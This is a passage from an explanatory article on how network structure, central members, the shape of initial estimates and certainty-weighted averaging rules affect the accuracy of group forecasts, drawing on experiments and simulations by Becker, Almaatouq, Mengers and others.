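In October 2017 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, printed a letter about it, *Solving problems in social groups* (Bruggeman, 2017). Bruggeman writes that the average of many inaccurate ideas is often very accurate if people arrive at them independently, but that social influence makes a group converge on one inaccurate idea, which is groupthink. The four-link networks are a counterexample to this as a general rule, because their members' answers converged and the mean became slightly more accurate. The star networks fit Bruggeman's description when the central member was on the wrong side.

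Estimating a number and solving a problem also differ in ways that limit how far the results carry over. Becker explains in the dissertation that two bad estimates can average to a good one, because one may be too high and the other too low, but two bad solutions do not combine into a good one. Adding people to a group improves its estimates less and less, but it keeps raising the chance that somebody finds the best solution to a problem. The network also matters differently. In models of problem solving, the danger is that a mediocre solution spreads so fast that everyone stops looking, which can happen even without a central member.

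A growth forecast is an estimate in this sense, so the star experiment is closer to a forecasting panel than to a committee choosing a policy. But the participants were judging photographs they could already see. They had a minute for each answer, received no new information between answers except their neighbours' average, and stopped after two revisions. They also knew nothing about the network, and the screen was the same in every network, so the outer members of a star could not tell that the "average" they saw was one person's answer. Economists on a panel usually know when they are listening to the chair. They might give the chair's view less weight than the participants gave the "average", because they know it is one person's opinion, or more weight, because it is the chair's.

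## When does a central member make the forecast better?

In the star experiment, groups usually improved only when the central member's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth. Because the central member was chosen at random, the probability of getting a helpful one equaled the share of members on that side. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) call this share φ and use it as a rule of thumb. A centralized group will probably improve if φ is above one half and get worse if it is below.

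### Five estimates, one of them wild

Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 70, and their first estimates are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 240. Their mean is 100, which is 30 too high because of the 240. Four of the five estimates lie below the mean, as does the true value, so φ is 80%.

If one of the five is at the centre of the same kind of star that the five economists formed, the central member's 5/13 share moves the group's mean 3/13 of the way, or about 23%, toward the member's own first estimate. The table also gives the result of a much stronger pull.

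| Central member's first estimate | Group forecast in the star (moves 23% of the way) | Group forecast if it moves 60% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.5 | 70 |
| 60 | 90.8 | 76 |
| 70 | 93.1 | 82 |
| 80 | 95.4 | 88 |
| 240 | 132.3 | 184 |

With the truth at 70, the star is more accurate than the plain mean for four of the five possible central members. Its average error over the five cases is still 30, the same as the plain mean's, because the four improvements add up to about 32 points and the error grows by about 32 points when the person who said 240 is at the centre. The average squared error rises from 900 to about 1,170, because squaring gives more weight to that one large error.

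A stronger pull toward any of the other four would do no harm here, because each of them is closer to 70 than the mean is. If the truth is 90, φ is still 80% and the star helps in the same four cases. But moving the mean 60% of the way toward the person who said 50 or 60 overshoots the truth so far that the forecast gets worse. In general, a pull toward the truth helps as long as it moves the mean by less than twice the mean's distance from the truth.

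A group whose mean is already close to the truth has little to gain from a central member and can easily overshoot. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reports a similar result from a simulation model, in which stronger social influence generally helped groups that started far from the truth and harmed groups that started close to it.

If the truth is 130, the result reverses for the same five estimates. Only the person who said 240 is on the truth's side of the mean, so φ is 20%, and the star makes the forecast worse with anyone else at the centre.

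### Why lopsided estimates favour a centre

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, worked out how often a centre helps for different spreads of first estimates. They published the final version two years later as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. Their model mixes the first estimate of one influential person, $x_1$, with the plain mean of the group:

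$$\text{group forecast} = \omega\,x_1 + (1-\omega)\,\bar{x}$$

If ω is 0, the group forecast is the plain mean, and if ω is 1, it is the influential person's forecast. A star of *n* people has ω = (*n* − 2)/(3*n* − 2). This gives the 3/13 in the example and approaches one third in large groups. The influential person is a random member of the group. Almaatouq and colleagues calculate Ω, the probability that the group forecast is closer to the truth than the plain mean.

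Estimates of positive quantities are often lopsided, with many low guesses and a few very high ones. A common description is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve. Its median is lower than its mean, so a randomly chosen central member is more likely than not to be below the mean and pull the group down. In a large group, the central member helps more than half the time if the truth is below the median, and hurts more than half the time if the truth is above the mean. If the truth lies between the two, Ω is close to one half and can be above or below it.

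Guesses about jars of small objects show how overshooting produces that near tie. In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds* (Kao, Berdahl and colleagues, 2018), 812 people each estimated the number of objects in one jar, which held between 54 and 27,852. The guesses were roughly log-normal, and their typical size and spread changed predictably with the true number. For a jar of 659 objects, the fitted lines put the median guess at about 560 and the mean at about 735. About 64% of people would guess below the mean, and the truth is also below it, so φ is 64%. But a large star moves a third of the way toward its central member, and a central member who guesses below about 280 would pull the group so far down that it ends up worse than it began. The star therefore beats the plain mean only about 47% of the time. If the group moved no more than a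 fifth of the way, even the lowest guess could not pull it too far, and the star would beat the mean the full 64% of the time.

The case for a centre is strongest when the estimates are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than under a bell curve. Almaatouq and colleagues prove this using a threshold well above the truth. Suppose the central member's estimate is below the threshold and the plain mean is above it. Mixing in the central member's estimate then lowers the forecast, and if the threshold is high enough, the forecast stays above the truth and so moves closer to it. A random member is very likely to be below a high threshold, and the plain mean will be above it if just one other member's estimate is more than *n* times the threshold. When tails are heavy enough, as in a Pareto distribution with no finite mean, a large group almost certainly contains such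 a member, and Ω approaches one.

When estimates follow a bell curve, the chance of an estimate that extreme approaches zero as the group grows, so the argument does not support centralization. In simulations of 50 people whose estimates followed a bell curve with negative values made positive, Ω never rose above 0.6, whatever the bias or spread.

Ω measures how often a forecast weighted towards a central member beats the plain mean, but not by how much, and Almaatouq and colleagues state that this matters. A randomly chosen centre adds random error without changing the expected value, so the plain mean has the lowest expected squared error of any weighted average in the model, as long as the variance is finite. The centralised forecast can beat the plain mean most of the time and still do worse on average, as it did with the five estimates. Someone who mainly wants to avoid large errors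 should prefer the plain mean even when Ω is above one half.

That result depends on members being interchangeable. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026) assigns each member an individual bias, so shifting influence toward less biased members can reduce the group's error. The method adjusts how far each person moves toward others' views, on the grounds that this is more practical than redesigning who influences whom. An organiser would need to know the members' biases to choose these adjustments well.

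### Four experiments, reanalysed

To test the model on people, Almaatouq and colleagues pooled four published experiments, including the Zurich study and the star experiment. Together these covered 2,885 participants in 99 groups and 54 estimation tasks. Participants first estimated alone and later revised their estimates. In between, most exchanged estimates or messages, but the control groups did not communicate.

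For each task, Almaatouq and colleagues compared how well a log-normal distribution and a bell curve fitted the first estimates. Their measure, *R*, is 0 when the bell curve is certainly the better fit, 1 when the log-normal certainly is, and 0.5 when they fit equally well. *R* was above 0.5 for most tasks.

Groups that communicated were more likely to improve on tasks with a higher *R*. The equation in the 2020 version gives a typical group a 45% chance of improving when *R* is 0.5 and 59% when it is 0.6. Communication raised the error of the group forecast, compared with no communication, when *R* was below about 0.5 and lowered it when *R* was above that. Almaatouq and colleagues conclude that centralization helps when first estimates are heavy-tailed and hurts when they are not.

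The evidence for that conclusion is less direct than it sounds, because the analysis treats every group that communicated as centralized, even groups in which everyone had the same number of links. It does so because the plain mean of the first estimates weights everyone equally, so any communication can only make influence less equal. The analysis therefore compares communicating with not communicating, and does not test a star network against an evenly connected one.

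The result on error also depends on how one measures heavy tails. Almaatouq and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other measures, and all three predicted whether a group would improve. For the size of the error, the same reversal appeared with only one of them, an estimate of how slowly the tail thins out. It did not appear with skewness (how lopsided the estimates are) or kurtosis (how much extreme values contribute to the spread).

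### Talking and exchanging numbers

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát suggested that conversation can centralize influence, because a talkative or persuasive person can sway everyone else. An open discussion may therefore act like a star network even though everyone hears everyone. When people can see only one another's numbers, nobody can gain much influence except by refusing to change their own. If they are right, φ should matter a lot for discussion and little for an exchange of numbers.

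Becker and colleagues tested this with 4,000 people in 200 groups of 20. Half of the groups discussed a question in a chatroom for three minutes. The other half spent three minutes revising numeric estimates in rounds, and before each revision members saw a list of everyone's latest estimates and the average of the others'. Each person took part once and answered one of ten questions, such as how much a Van Gogh drawing fetched at auction or how many shootings an archive recorded in Chicago in 2018. They had pretested the questions so that φ would vary. Most first estimates lay on the truth's side of the mean in 49.5% of trials and on the other side in 46.5%, with an even split in the rest.

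| Share of trials in which the group mean became more accurate | Most members on the truth's side | Most members on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, new experiment | 69% | 40% |
| Numbers only, new experiment | 49% | 44% |
| Chat, earlier data | 66% | 36% |
| Numbers only, earlier data | 63% | 58% |

The earlier data come from the same four experiments that Almaatouq and colleagues had pooled, only one of which used chat.

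The difference for chat is large, appears in both sets of data, and helps explain why studies of group discussion disagree. In the earlier experiments, most members started on the truth's side in 63% of trials and on the other side in 29%, so the choice of questions favoured discussion. Averaged over all questions in the new experiment, chat improved the forecast in 54% of trials and numeric exchange in 45%, and neither rate is distinguishable from 50%.

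The evidence for some of the comparisons is weaker than for the overall pattern. When most members were on the wrong side, chat improved only 40% of groups in the new experiment, but with so few trials this could be chance (P = 0.22). Numeric exchange improved only slightly more, 44%. When most members were on the right side, chat's advantage over numeric exchange was close to conventional significance (P = 0.06). In the earlier data, by contrast, numeric exchange was clearly better than chat when most members were on the wrong side, and the two were about equal when most were on the right side.

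Becker and colleagues treated whoever sent the most messages as the most central member. They found that groups were significantly more likely to improve when that person's first estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth. Talkative people were not noticeably better or worse estimators. The correlation between how much people wrote and how large their errors were was −0.01 in the earlier data and 0.05 in the new experiment. People who talk a lot therefore seem to gain influence without being more accurate, which is close to the random placement that the model assumes.

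Some of this link may come from the majority and not from the talker, however, because when most members are on the truth's side, the most talkative member probably is too. A more direct test is whether φ matters more in groups where a few people do most of the talking. Becker and colleagues measured how concentrated the talking was with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality, applied to the number of messages each member sent. The effect went in the expected direction in both data sets but was not significant in either (P = 0.31 and 0.32). Their preregistered version of the test had produced a significant result, but it mistakenly left out members who sent no messages, and the result was no longer significant once they corrected this. They had warned that a proper test would need an infeasibly large sample.

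The pattern could also arise without a central member. Among the five estimators, the person who said 240 might hear the others' reasons and lower their guess, which would move the group's mean toward the truth. Since φ is high whenever a few wild guesses have dragged the mean away from everyone else, it would predict improvement in this case too. The experiment is good evidence that discussion helps when most people start on the same side of the mean as the truth, but much weaker evidence that this happens because one person dominates.

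### Which case applies?

φ cannot be calculated from the first estimates alone, because it also depends on the true answer, which a forecaster does not have. For example, the estimates 50, 60, 70, 80 and 240 favour a centre if the truth is 70 and count against one if the truth is 130. An organiser can calculate *R* before the answer is known, but it describes only the shape of the estimates, which is the same in both cases.

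Heavy tails are common enough to assume by default. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examines 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts, and finds large disagreements with the consensus much more often than a bell curve would produce, at similar rates for experts and novices. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* also finds heavy tails in expert forecasts collected over decades, and finds that adding experts to such panels made the combined forecast worse. But both tails can be heavy, so knowing that someone on the panel will probably be far from the rest does not tell an organiser whether the mean will be too high or too low.

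In professional economic forecasts, the majority's position can reveal little about where the truth lies. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) analysed 15,455 sets of forecasts from a quarterly survey of economists by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with 35 economists in a typical set. The median was closer to the truth than the mean in 50.4% of them. At least half of a panel always lies on the same side of the mean as the median, so φ is at least one half whenever the median is closer. It is also at least one half when the mean is closer but the truth lies slightly toward the median. Even so, the majority of economists seems to have been on the truth's side not much more often than a coin flip would put them there.

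In about a third of the sets, more than half of the economists were closer to the truth than the mean was, so a pull of any strength toward any one of that majority would have helped. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also point out that the skew of a panel's forecasts has no meaningful correlation with the error of its mean, so an organiser could not have used skew to identify these cases.

Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, tested rules that use a group's estimates to change who hears whom while members are still revising. One rule for yes-or-no questions checks whether the group's mean probability is above or below 50%. It then makes the three members who lean furthest the other way listen to the member who leans furthest in the same direction as the mean. Such rules could improve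 accuracy in simulations and in an online experiment without anyone knowing the answer, but whether they did depended on the first estimates.

Past questions of the same kind offer more help, because their answers are known. When people estimated the number of objects in a jar, the mean was too high in four of Kao and colleagues' five data sets, the median was too low in four, and the error varied smoothly with the true number. *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) also starts from a known relationship between the size of a quantity and how far people underestimate it. An organiser who keeps every member's first estimate can work out φ for each question once the answer is known, and see whether the majority tends to start on the truth's side.

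The record has to be long, though. If the majority starts on the truth's side in 64% of questions, that rate would still be hard to tell from chance after 20 questions. It would take about 50 independent questions to put the rate two standard errors above one half. A panel that makes one forecast each quarter would need more than twelve years to collect them, and its membership and the economy would have to stay much the same throughout.

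## How does weighting by certainty change the pull?

The four outer economists gave half their weight to the central member's view in every round. In the first round that view was one person's forecast, and in the second it was the mean of all five first forecasts. If the central member had also told them how certain each view was, they could have given the mean more weight than the single forecast.

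Adaptive weighting can be based on how certain members say they are. In 2024, Mengers, Raoufi and colleagues tested two such rules on simulated groups in *Leveraging uncertainty in collective opinion dynamics with heterogeneity*. One rule greatly reduced the pull of a central member, and the other left it unchanged. Both did badly when central members claimed far more certainty than they had.

### The simulated groups

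Each group had 100 members, who all revised their opinions at the same time, ten times. The true value was zero, and each member's first opinion was that value plus a random error from a bell curve. Members knew the typical size of their own errors, which was 5 for everyone in the most even groups and ranged from 2.5 to 7.5 in the most uneven ones.

A member's precision is one divided by the square of the typical error, so halving the error quadruples the precision. In the most uneven groups, the best-informed members had up to nine times the precision of the worst-informed. The plain mean of 100 such opinions has an expected squared error of about 0.27, and the best possible weights would lower it by about 30%, to about 0.19.

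Mengers and colleagues started with a star network. To spread the links more evenly, they added links at random, removed the same number, and reconnected any parts that had become disconnected. This kept the average at about two links per member, so any difference in results came from how unequally members shared the links, not from the number of links. They ran 100 simulations for each combination of settings and averaged the results.

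They scored a group by its members' average squared distance from the truth, which, by the diversity prediction theorem, equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of the members' opinions. They used the variance after ten rounds as a measure of how fast the group was agreeing. They called the squared error of the mean "bias", but the first opinions were right on average, so this error is random.

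### Four rules for revising

Two of the four rules, averaging with one universal weight and equal-neighbour averaging, use fixed weights. In the first, every member puts the same fraction of the weight on their own opinion and splits the rest equally among their neighbours. Mengers and colleagues tried fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept whichever worked best in each setting. A real group could not do this without knowing the answers, so the rule is a demanding standard of comparison.

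Under the independent-evidence rule, members also state their precision, and listeners weight each opinion by it. If $x_j$ is member *j*'s opinion, $p_j$ is that member's stated precision, and the sums run over member *i* and all of *i*'s neighbours, the new opinion and the new precision are

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{\sum_j p_j(t)\,x_j(t)}{\sum_j p_j(t)}, \qquad p_i(t+1) = \sum_j p_j(t)$$

The formula for the opinion gives the most accurate weighted average possible when the opinions have independent errors. The formula for the precision is a sum because independent evidence adds up. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two independent estimates, each with a variance of 1, combine into one with a variance of 0.5. Mengers and colleagues took the idea from robotics, where robots use the same arithmetic to merge readings from several sensors.

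After one round of talk, neighbours' opinions are no longer independent, because they are partly based on the same initial opinions. If one estimate has a variance of 1 and a second is only a copy of it, hearing the second adds no information, and the variance should stay at 1. Calculating the exact overlap between opinions would require a record of every exchange in the network, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in large groups.

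The cautious rule is a way around this. Its formula for the opinion is the same, but its formula for the precision is

$$p_i(t+1) = \frac{\sum_j p_j(t)^2}{\sum_j p_j(t)}$$

This averages the neighbourhood's precisions, weighting each one by itself. The result can never exceed the highest precision in the neighbourhood, and for two estimates with a variance of 1 it leaves the variance at 1. Engineers call the underlying method covariance intersection. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), it stays consistent whatever the true overlap between the estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that the method gives pessimistic results, because it treats all the estimates as fully correlated and so gains nothing from independent information.

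The cautious rule does not quite have that guarantee. Standard covariance intersection uses the same mixing weights for the variance and the opinion. In this version, that would mean weighting each opinion by the square of its precision, but Mengers and colleagues weight opinions by ordinary precision. Suppose two people have typical errors of 1 and 0.5, and their errors are perfectly correlated. The rule gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the combined opinion has a typical error of 0.6, but the stated error is 0.54.

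### How much weight the central member keeps

Mengers and colleagues simulated these rules but gave no formula for the forecast a group settles on. One follows from their equations, but the derivation and the figures below are not from their paper.

Multiply each member's opinion by their precision and call the product $q_i$. Under the independent-evidence rule, $q_i$ and $p_i$ then change in the same way. In each round, a member's new total is the sum of their own total and their neighbours' totals, and their opinion is $q_i$ divided by $p_i$. When people keep adding up their neighbours' totals, whatever started with a given member ends up counting in proportion to that member's eigenvector centrality, $v_i$. The influence shares are therefore

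$$s_i = \frac{v_i\,p_i(0)}{\sum_j v_j\,p_j(0)}$$

A member's share is proportional to their eigenvector centrality times the precision they first stated. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan (2018) had already proved this in *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, for a model in which people use the same rule. The centrality here is computed from the links alone, and it gives the wrong shares when weights are fixed.

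In a star, the central member's eigenvector centrality is $\sqrt{N-1}$ times that of each outer member. If everyone states the same certainty, the central member's share is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{\sqrt{N-1} + (N-1)} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{N-1}}$$

In a group of 100, the central member's share is 9%, against 34% under equal-neighbour averaging. The effective number of forecasters rises from about 8.5 to about 60. The central share falls as the group grows, from 25% with ten people to 3% with 1,000, whereas under equal-neighbour averaging it never falls below a third. A very large star whose members use this rule would therefore get close to the truth. In a group of 100, though, the central member still has nine times the weight it would have in a plain mean.

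For the five economists, the share is one third, and the group settles at 2.67% instead of 2.77%. The table shows each round, with everyone's initial precision set to 1.

| Round | Central member (precision) | Each of the others (precision) | Group forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 4.00 (1) | 2.00 (1) | 2.40 |
| 1 | 2.40 (5) | 3.00 (2) | 2.88 |
| 2 | 2.77 (13) | 2.57 (7) | 2.61 |
| 3 | 2.63 (41) | 2.70 (20) | 2.69 |
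| Settled | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The first round is the same as under equal-neighbour averaging, because everyone has stated the same certainty. In the second round, the outer economists know that the central member's 2.4 combines five forecasts and their own 3.0 combines two. They weight them 5 to 2 and move to 2.57, whereas equal weights would have moved them only to 2.70.

In a 100-person star, the central member's first forecast still makes up 49.5% of the group forecast after one round, so weighting by certainty doesn't protect a panel that revises only once. After two rounds the share falls to 2.3%, because each outer member has now heard the central member's revised view, which carries the weight of 100 people. After three rounds it is back up to 25%. In the second round, the central member heard from 99 people who had each already mixed in the central member's first forecast, and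 so counted that forecast 100 times among 298 pieces of seemingly separate evidence. The outer members then heard the resulting view in the third round. The swings shrink slowly, and the share is 12% after nine rounds and 7% after ten.

If everyone states the same precision, the cautious rule changes nothing. The average of those precisions is the same number, so the weights stay equal in every round and the rule reduces to equal-neighbour averaging. If all members also keep the same fraction of weight on their own opinions, each member's influence is proportional to their number of links, and the central member of a star has half the total. The size of that fraction affects only how long the group takes to settle, provided it is strictly between 0 and 1. At 1 nobody moves, and at 0 the central member and the others swap views every round and never settle.

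| Rule, with equal stated certainty | Central member's share, star of 100 | Effective number of forecasters | Where the five economists settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal weight | 50% | 4.0 | 3.00% |
| Equal-neighbour averaging | 34% | 8.5 | 2.77% |
| Independent-evidence rule | 9% | 60 | 2.67% |
| Cautious rule | 34% | 8.5 | 2.77% |

In an illustration consistent with the table, Mengers and colleagues started the same star network from the same opinions under all four rules. The group ended near the neutral value under the independent-evidence rule and leaned toward the central member under the other three.

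### When the rules helped

In the full set of simulations, both certainty-based rules did about as well as the two fixed-weight rules when members were similar, and better when members differed in information or centrality. Unequal information made almost no difference to the fixed-weight rules, which cannot use it. The independent-evidence rule gained the most from unequal centrality. Across networks, the cautious rule performed much like averaging with the best universal weight, and it improved when some members were better informed than others.

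The groups also agreed faster when members were less alike. Well-informed members moved little and drew their neighbours toward them, and those neighbours, now more certain, did the same to their own neighbours. Mengers and colleagues traced this process in a network of 26 members with six neighbours each, where one member started with much more certainty than the rest. That member had the most influence at first, but as the neighbours became certain too, influence moved outward to the members on the border between the certain and the uncertain.

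In a network like that one, everybody has the same eigenvector centrality, so the formula makes each member's final share proportional to stated precision alone. Razaq and Altafini's result on members who differ in accuracy implies that these are the statistically best weights. The members still count the same evidence many times, but they count everyone's equally often, so the repetition doesn't change the settled forecast.

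Repetition does harm when some members' evidence is repeated more often than others'. Mengers and colleagues found that when members were equally well informed and their network was fairly even, the independent-evidence rule left the group's mean further from the truth than the other rules did. They attribute this to the rule's false assumption that neighbours' opinions are independent. Their most even networks were still random, with some members better connected than others.

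Palermo and colleagues simulated two groups of 50 that show how large the effect can be, although neither has a central member. Suppose the less connected group's forecasts are all one point too high, the better-connected group's are all one point too low, and everyone starts with the same stated certainty. Under equal-neighbour averaging, the better-connected group has 63% of the influence, and the combined forecast settles 0.26 points too low. Under the independent-evidence rule, it has 84%, and the combined forecast settles 0.68 points too low. The better-connected group's forecasts travel along more routes, and its members treat each one that returns to them as new support. They become more certain, which gives their forecasts still more weight.

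This rule therefore greatly reduces the influence of a single hub whose contacts don't talk to one another, but it increases the influence of a cluster whose members all talk among themselves.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan describe the process as copies of each person's first evidence flowing through the network. In every round, people pass on all the copies they hold and also keep them. The number of copies of Ann's evidence that Bob holds after a given number of rounds equals the number of routes of that length from Ann to Bob, including routes that pause at someone for a round. In the five-person star, each outer economist holds seven copies after two rounds: two of the central member's forecast, two of their own, and one from each of the other three.

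Stated certainty therefore soon stops matching the evidence behind a forecast. After three rounds, the central economist in the table claims the evidence of 41 people in a group of five. After ten rounds, the central member of a 100-person star would claim the evidence of about 120 billion people, although the group's settled forecast is worth the evidence of about 60. The cautious rule understates certainty instead. Members of the same star would each keep claiming one person's evidence, although their settled forecast is worth that of 8.5 people. Under either rule, anyone who receives the group's forecast should ignore its stated certainty.

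Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured overconfidence with AI agents reading the same source. When the number of their reports rose from 1 to 32, the share of cases in which the combined forecast's stated range contained the truth fell from 94% to 26%.

People make the same mistake even when they don't state how certain they are. In *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015), each member of a group of four received a noisy private clue to a hidden number. The members then exchanged estimates for 16 rounds, and each group played four times with a new number. Everyone could see a diagram of who sent estimates to whom, so a perfectly rational participant could have discounted information that arrived more than once.

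In a circle, where everyone spoke to two others, the groups moved toward estimates that gave the four clues equal weight, as the averaging model predicts. In a lopsided network, the model of DeMarzo and colleagues predicts weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, and participants came close to these once they had some practice. Two of the four people each sent their estimates to two others, but the predicted weights for their clues are 19% and 36%, because the person with 36% spoke to someone whom everybody heard.

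An experiment by Corazzini and colleagues had suggested instead that the most influential people are those who listen to many others. Brandts and colleagues ran new sessions with the lopsided network from that experiment, and the results again fitted the averaging model. The results of these experiments support the assumption that people count shared evidence twice, but they cannot show whether stating certainty would help, because participants sent only numbers.

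Levy and Razin (2018), in *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, study a general rule under which people combine their neighbours' beliefs as if they were independent, which can lead to double counting. In their model, unlike in models that use DeGroot's averaging, a group's consensus can change over time and beliefs can become polarised.

### The overconfident central member

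Everything so far assumes that members state their certainty correctly. To test what happens when they do not, Mengers and colleagues gave all members equally accurate initial opinions, with a typical error of 5, and then assigned false certainties.

In one set of tests, members' false certainties were unrelated to their centrality. They did little damage unless the group was overconfident on average and its members' claims also varied widely. In the equations, if everyone overstates their precision by the same factor, the factor cancels out of every weight and no forecast changes. The damage occurs when some people claim much more precision than others. In the worst setting, claimed typical errors ranged from 0 to 5, so a few members claimed to be almost exactly right, and their neighbours gave those forecasts very large weights. When claimed errors ranged from 5 to 10, no member could claim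 more than four times the precision of another.

In the other tests, certainty depended on the number of neighbours. Errors rose sharply only when the best-connected members were also the most overconfident, and the rise was largest in the most centralized networks. In a pure star network at the strongest setting, the central member claimed a typical error about a hundredth the size of everyone else's. The formula for shares would give that member 99.9% of the influence.

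Much smaller exaggerations are enough to undo the rule's advantage. If the central member of a star claims *k* times the precision of the others without being any more accurate, the share becomes

$$\frac{k}{k+\sqrt{N-1}}$$

In a group of 100, a central member who claims ten times their true precision, or a typical error about a third of the true one, gets half the influence. The effective number of forecasters then falls from 60 to about four. Weighting by stated certainty does only as well as equal-neighbour averaging when the member overstates precision fivefold, which means claiming a typical error a little under half the true one. If the overstatement is larger, the group would do better to ignore stated certainty.

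Mengers and colleagues found that the cautious rule did worse than the independent-evidence rule wherever false certainty caused large errors. Under the cautious rule, a central member of the same star network who overstates their precision tenfold ends up with about 82% of the influence. After one round, each outer member has put ten elevenths of their weight on the central member's forecast and has taken over most of the claimed certainty. The central member has averaged in 99 less certain opinions, and the cautious formula lowers their precision from 10 to 1.8. The central member's forecast is now the only one that contains everybody's evidence, but it gets little weight in the next round.

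Understating certainty is much safer than overstating it. Mengers and colleagues found that underconfidence did little harm, especially among central members. If the central member of a 100-person star divides their stated precision by about ten, the formula reduces their share to the 1% they would have in a plain mean. In *Good decisions rely on the right mix of perspectives*, a summary from Science of Intelligence, the research cluster where the study was done, Mengers warns that central people or algorithms that become certain too soon can mislead everyone else.

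Even an honest central member can make the forecast worse. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan show that giving better information to a central but poorly informed person can increase the error of the consensus, because that person becomes confident enough to spread a view that is still not very good. For a star network with 99 equally informed outer members, their formula implies that the group's expected error rises as the central member's precision increases, until the central member is about eight times as precise as each of the others, and then falls. The group does better than it would with a central member who had no view only if the central member is at least about 79 times as precise as each of the others, with a typical error about one ninth of theirs. A chair who is only somewhat better informed than the panel would help more by passing on the others' forecasts and leaving out their own.

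### How far the results carry

Mengers and colleagues support the two rules with simulations and algebra, but did not test either rule on people. Their simulated members stated their certainty as an exact number, and their neighbours applied the formula without error. The network was fixed and connected, and each member held a single numerical opinion. Every claim was honest except in the tests of false certainty. Mengers and colleagues did not study members who deliberately overstate their certainty to gain influence, and leave that for later work.

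The first opinions were also right on average, so the simulations could not show the effect of a recurring bias. The formula for shares gives an estimate for a 100-person star. If the central member is always one point too high and states the same certainty as everyone else, this adds 0.09 points to the expected error under the independent-evidence rule and 0.34 under equal-neighbour averaging. A bias that all members share stays in the group forecast under all four rules, and under the independent-evidence rule, members also become steadily more certain of the biased forecast.

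Whether a real panel would gain from the independent-evidence rule depends on how far its central members overstate their precision. An organiser cannot judge this from the members' statements alone, and would have to compare the size of error they claimed with the errors they made on past forecasts.

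## Do other models agree that adaptive weights help?

Stated certainty reduced the central member's pull only when people described their own accuracy honestly. Other models base the weights on something else, such as past accuracy or known biases. In most of these models, adaptive weights can shrink the pull. But each needs information that a real panel may lack, and in one the pull remains.

Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, let people choose how much weight to keep on their own forecast. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*, has people give more weight to colleagues who came close to the truth on earlier questions. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* considers an organiser who sets how firmly each member holds to their first forecast. Dasaratha, Golub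 and Hak (2018), in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, study people who track a changing quantity and give each neighbour the statistically best weight.

| Model | What someone must know | What adapts | What happens to the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Como and colleagues | Everyone's accuracy and place in the network | Weight on one's own forecast | Disappears if all are equally accurate |
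| Eger | Who was close to the truth on past questions | Weight on each colleague | Fades as the record grows, but bias gets through |
| *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* | Each member's bias | Attachment to one's first forecast | Takes whatever value the organiser wants |
| Dasaratha and colleagues | How neighbours' errors vary together | Weight on each neighbour and on new information | Stays roughly proportional to the number of neighbours |

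### Choosing how much to trust oneself

In the game that Como and colleagues analyse, people divide their attention among others in fixed proportions and choose only their self-confidence, a number *z* between 0 and 1. In every round, a person's new forecast is *z* times their current one plus (1 − *z*) times the average of the others' forecasts, weighted by those proportions. First forecasts are unbiased and have independent errors, but some people are more accurate than others. Each person wants their final forecast to have the smallest possible variance.

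Self-confidence raises a person's influence, as it did for Carol in Wolitzky's three-person case. If $\pi_i$ is the influence share that member *i* would have when nobody added any self-confidence, the shares become

$$s_i = \frac{\pi_i/(1-z_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j/(1-z_j)}$$

As long as nobody chooses exactly 1, the whole group settles on one forecast, so everyone has the same variance to minimise. A member with too much influence for their accuracy puts too much of their own error into that forecast, and they can improve their own result by lowering their self-confidence. As before, the best shares are proportional to one divided by each member's error variance, $\sigma_i^2$, and the choices that produce them are

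$$z_i = 1 - \alpha\,\pi_i\,\sigma_i^2$$

for any positive α small enough to keep every *z* at zero or above. People who are central or inaccurate should therefore have less confidence in themselves.

Each such set of choices is a Nash equilibrium, so nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Como and colleagues prove that these are the only equilibria in which anyone who changed their choice alone would do worse. In these equilibria, the group forecasts as well as if a planner had collected all the first forecasts and weighted them ideally.

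Suppose the five economists in the star are equally accurate and start from equal-neighbour averaging. In one equilibrium, the central member adds no self-confidence and each of the others adds 0.6. The outer members then put 80% of their weight on their own forecasts and 20% on the central member's. As in the earlier example, these weights give everyone an equal share, so the group settles at its plain mean of 2.4%.

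Como and colleagues give an example with four people whose typical errors are 0.32, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.29. The third person is the most central and the least accurate. That person has 31% of the influence with no added self-confidence and 19% at equilibrium. From their figures, the typical error of the settled forecast falls only from 0.173 to 0.165, because influence in this network was already fairly even. In a star network of 100 equally accurate people, the same adjustment would cut the typical error by about 70%.

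The second person in the example ends up with the most self-confidence, despite not being the most accurate. That person is the least central of the four, and the extra self-confidence makes up for their low centrality.

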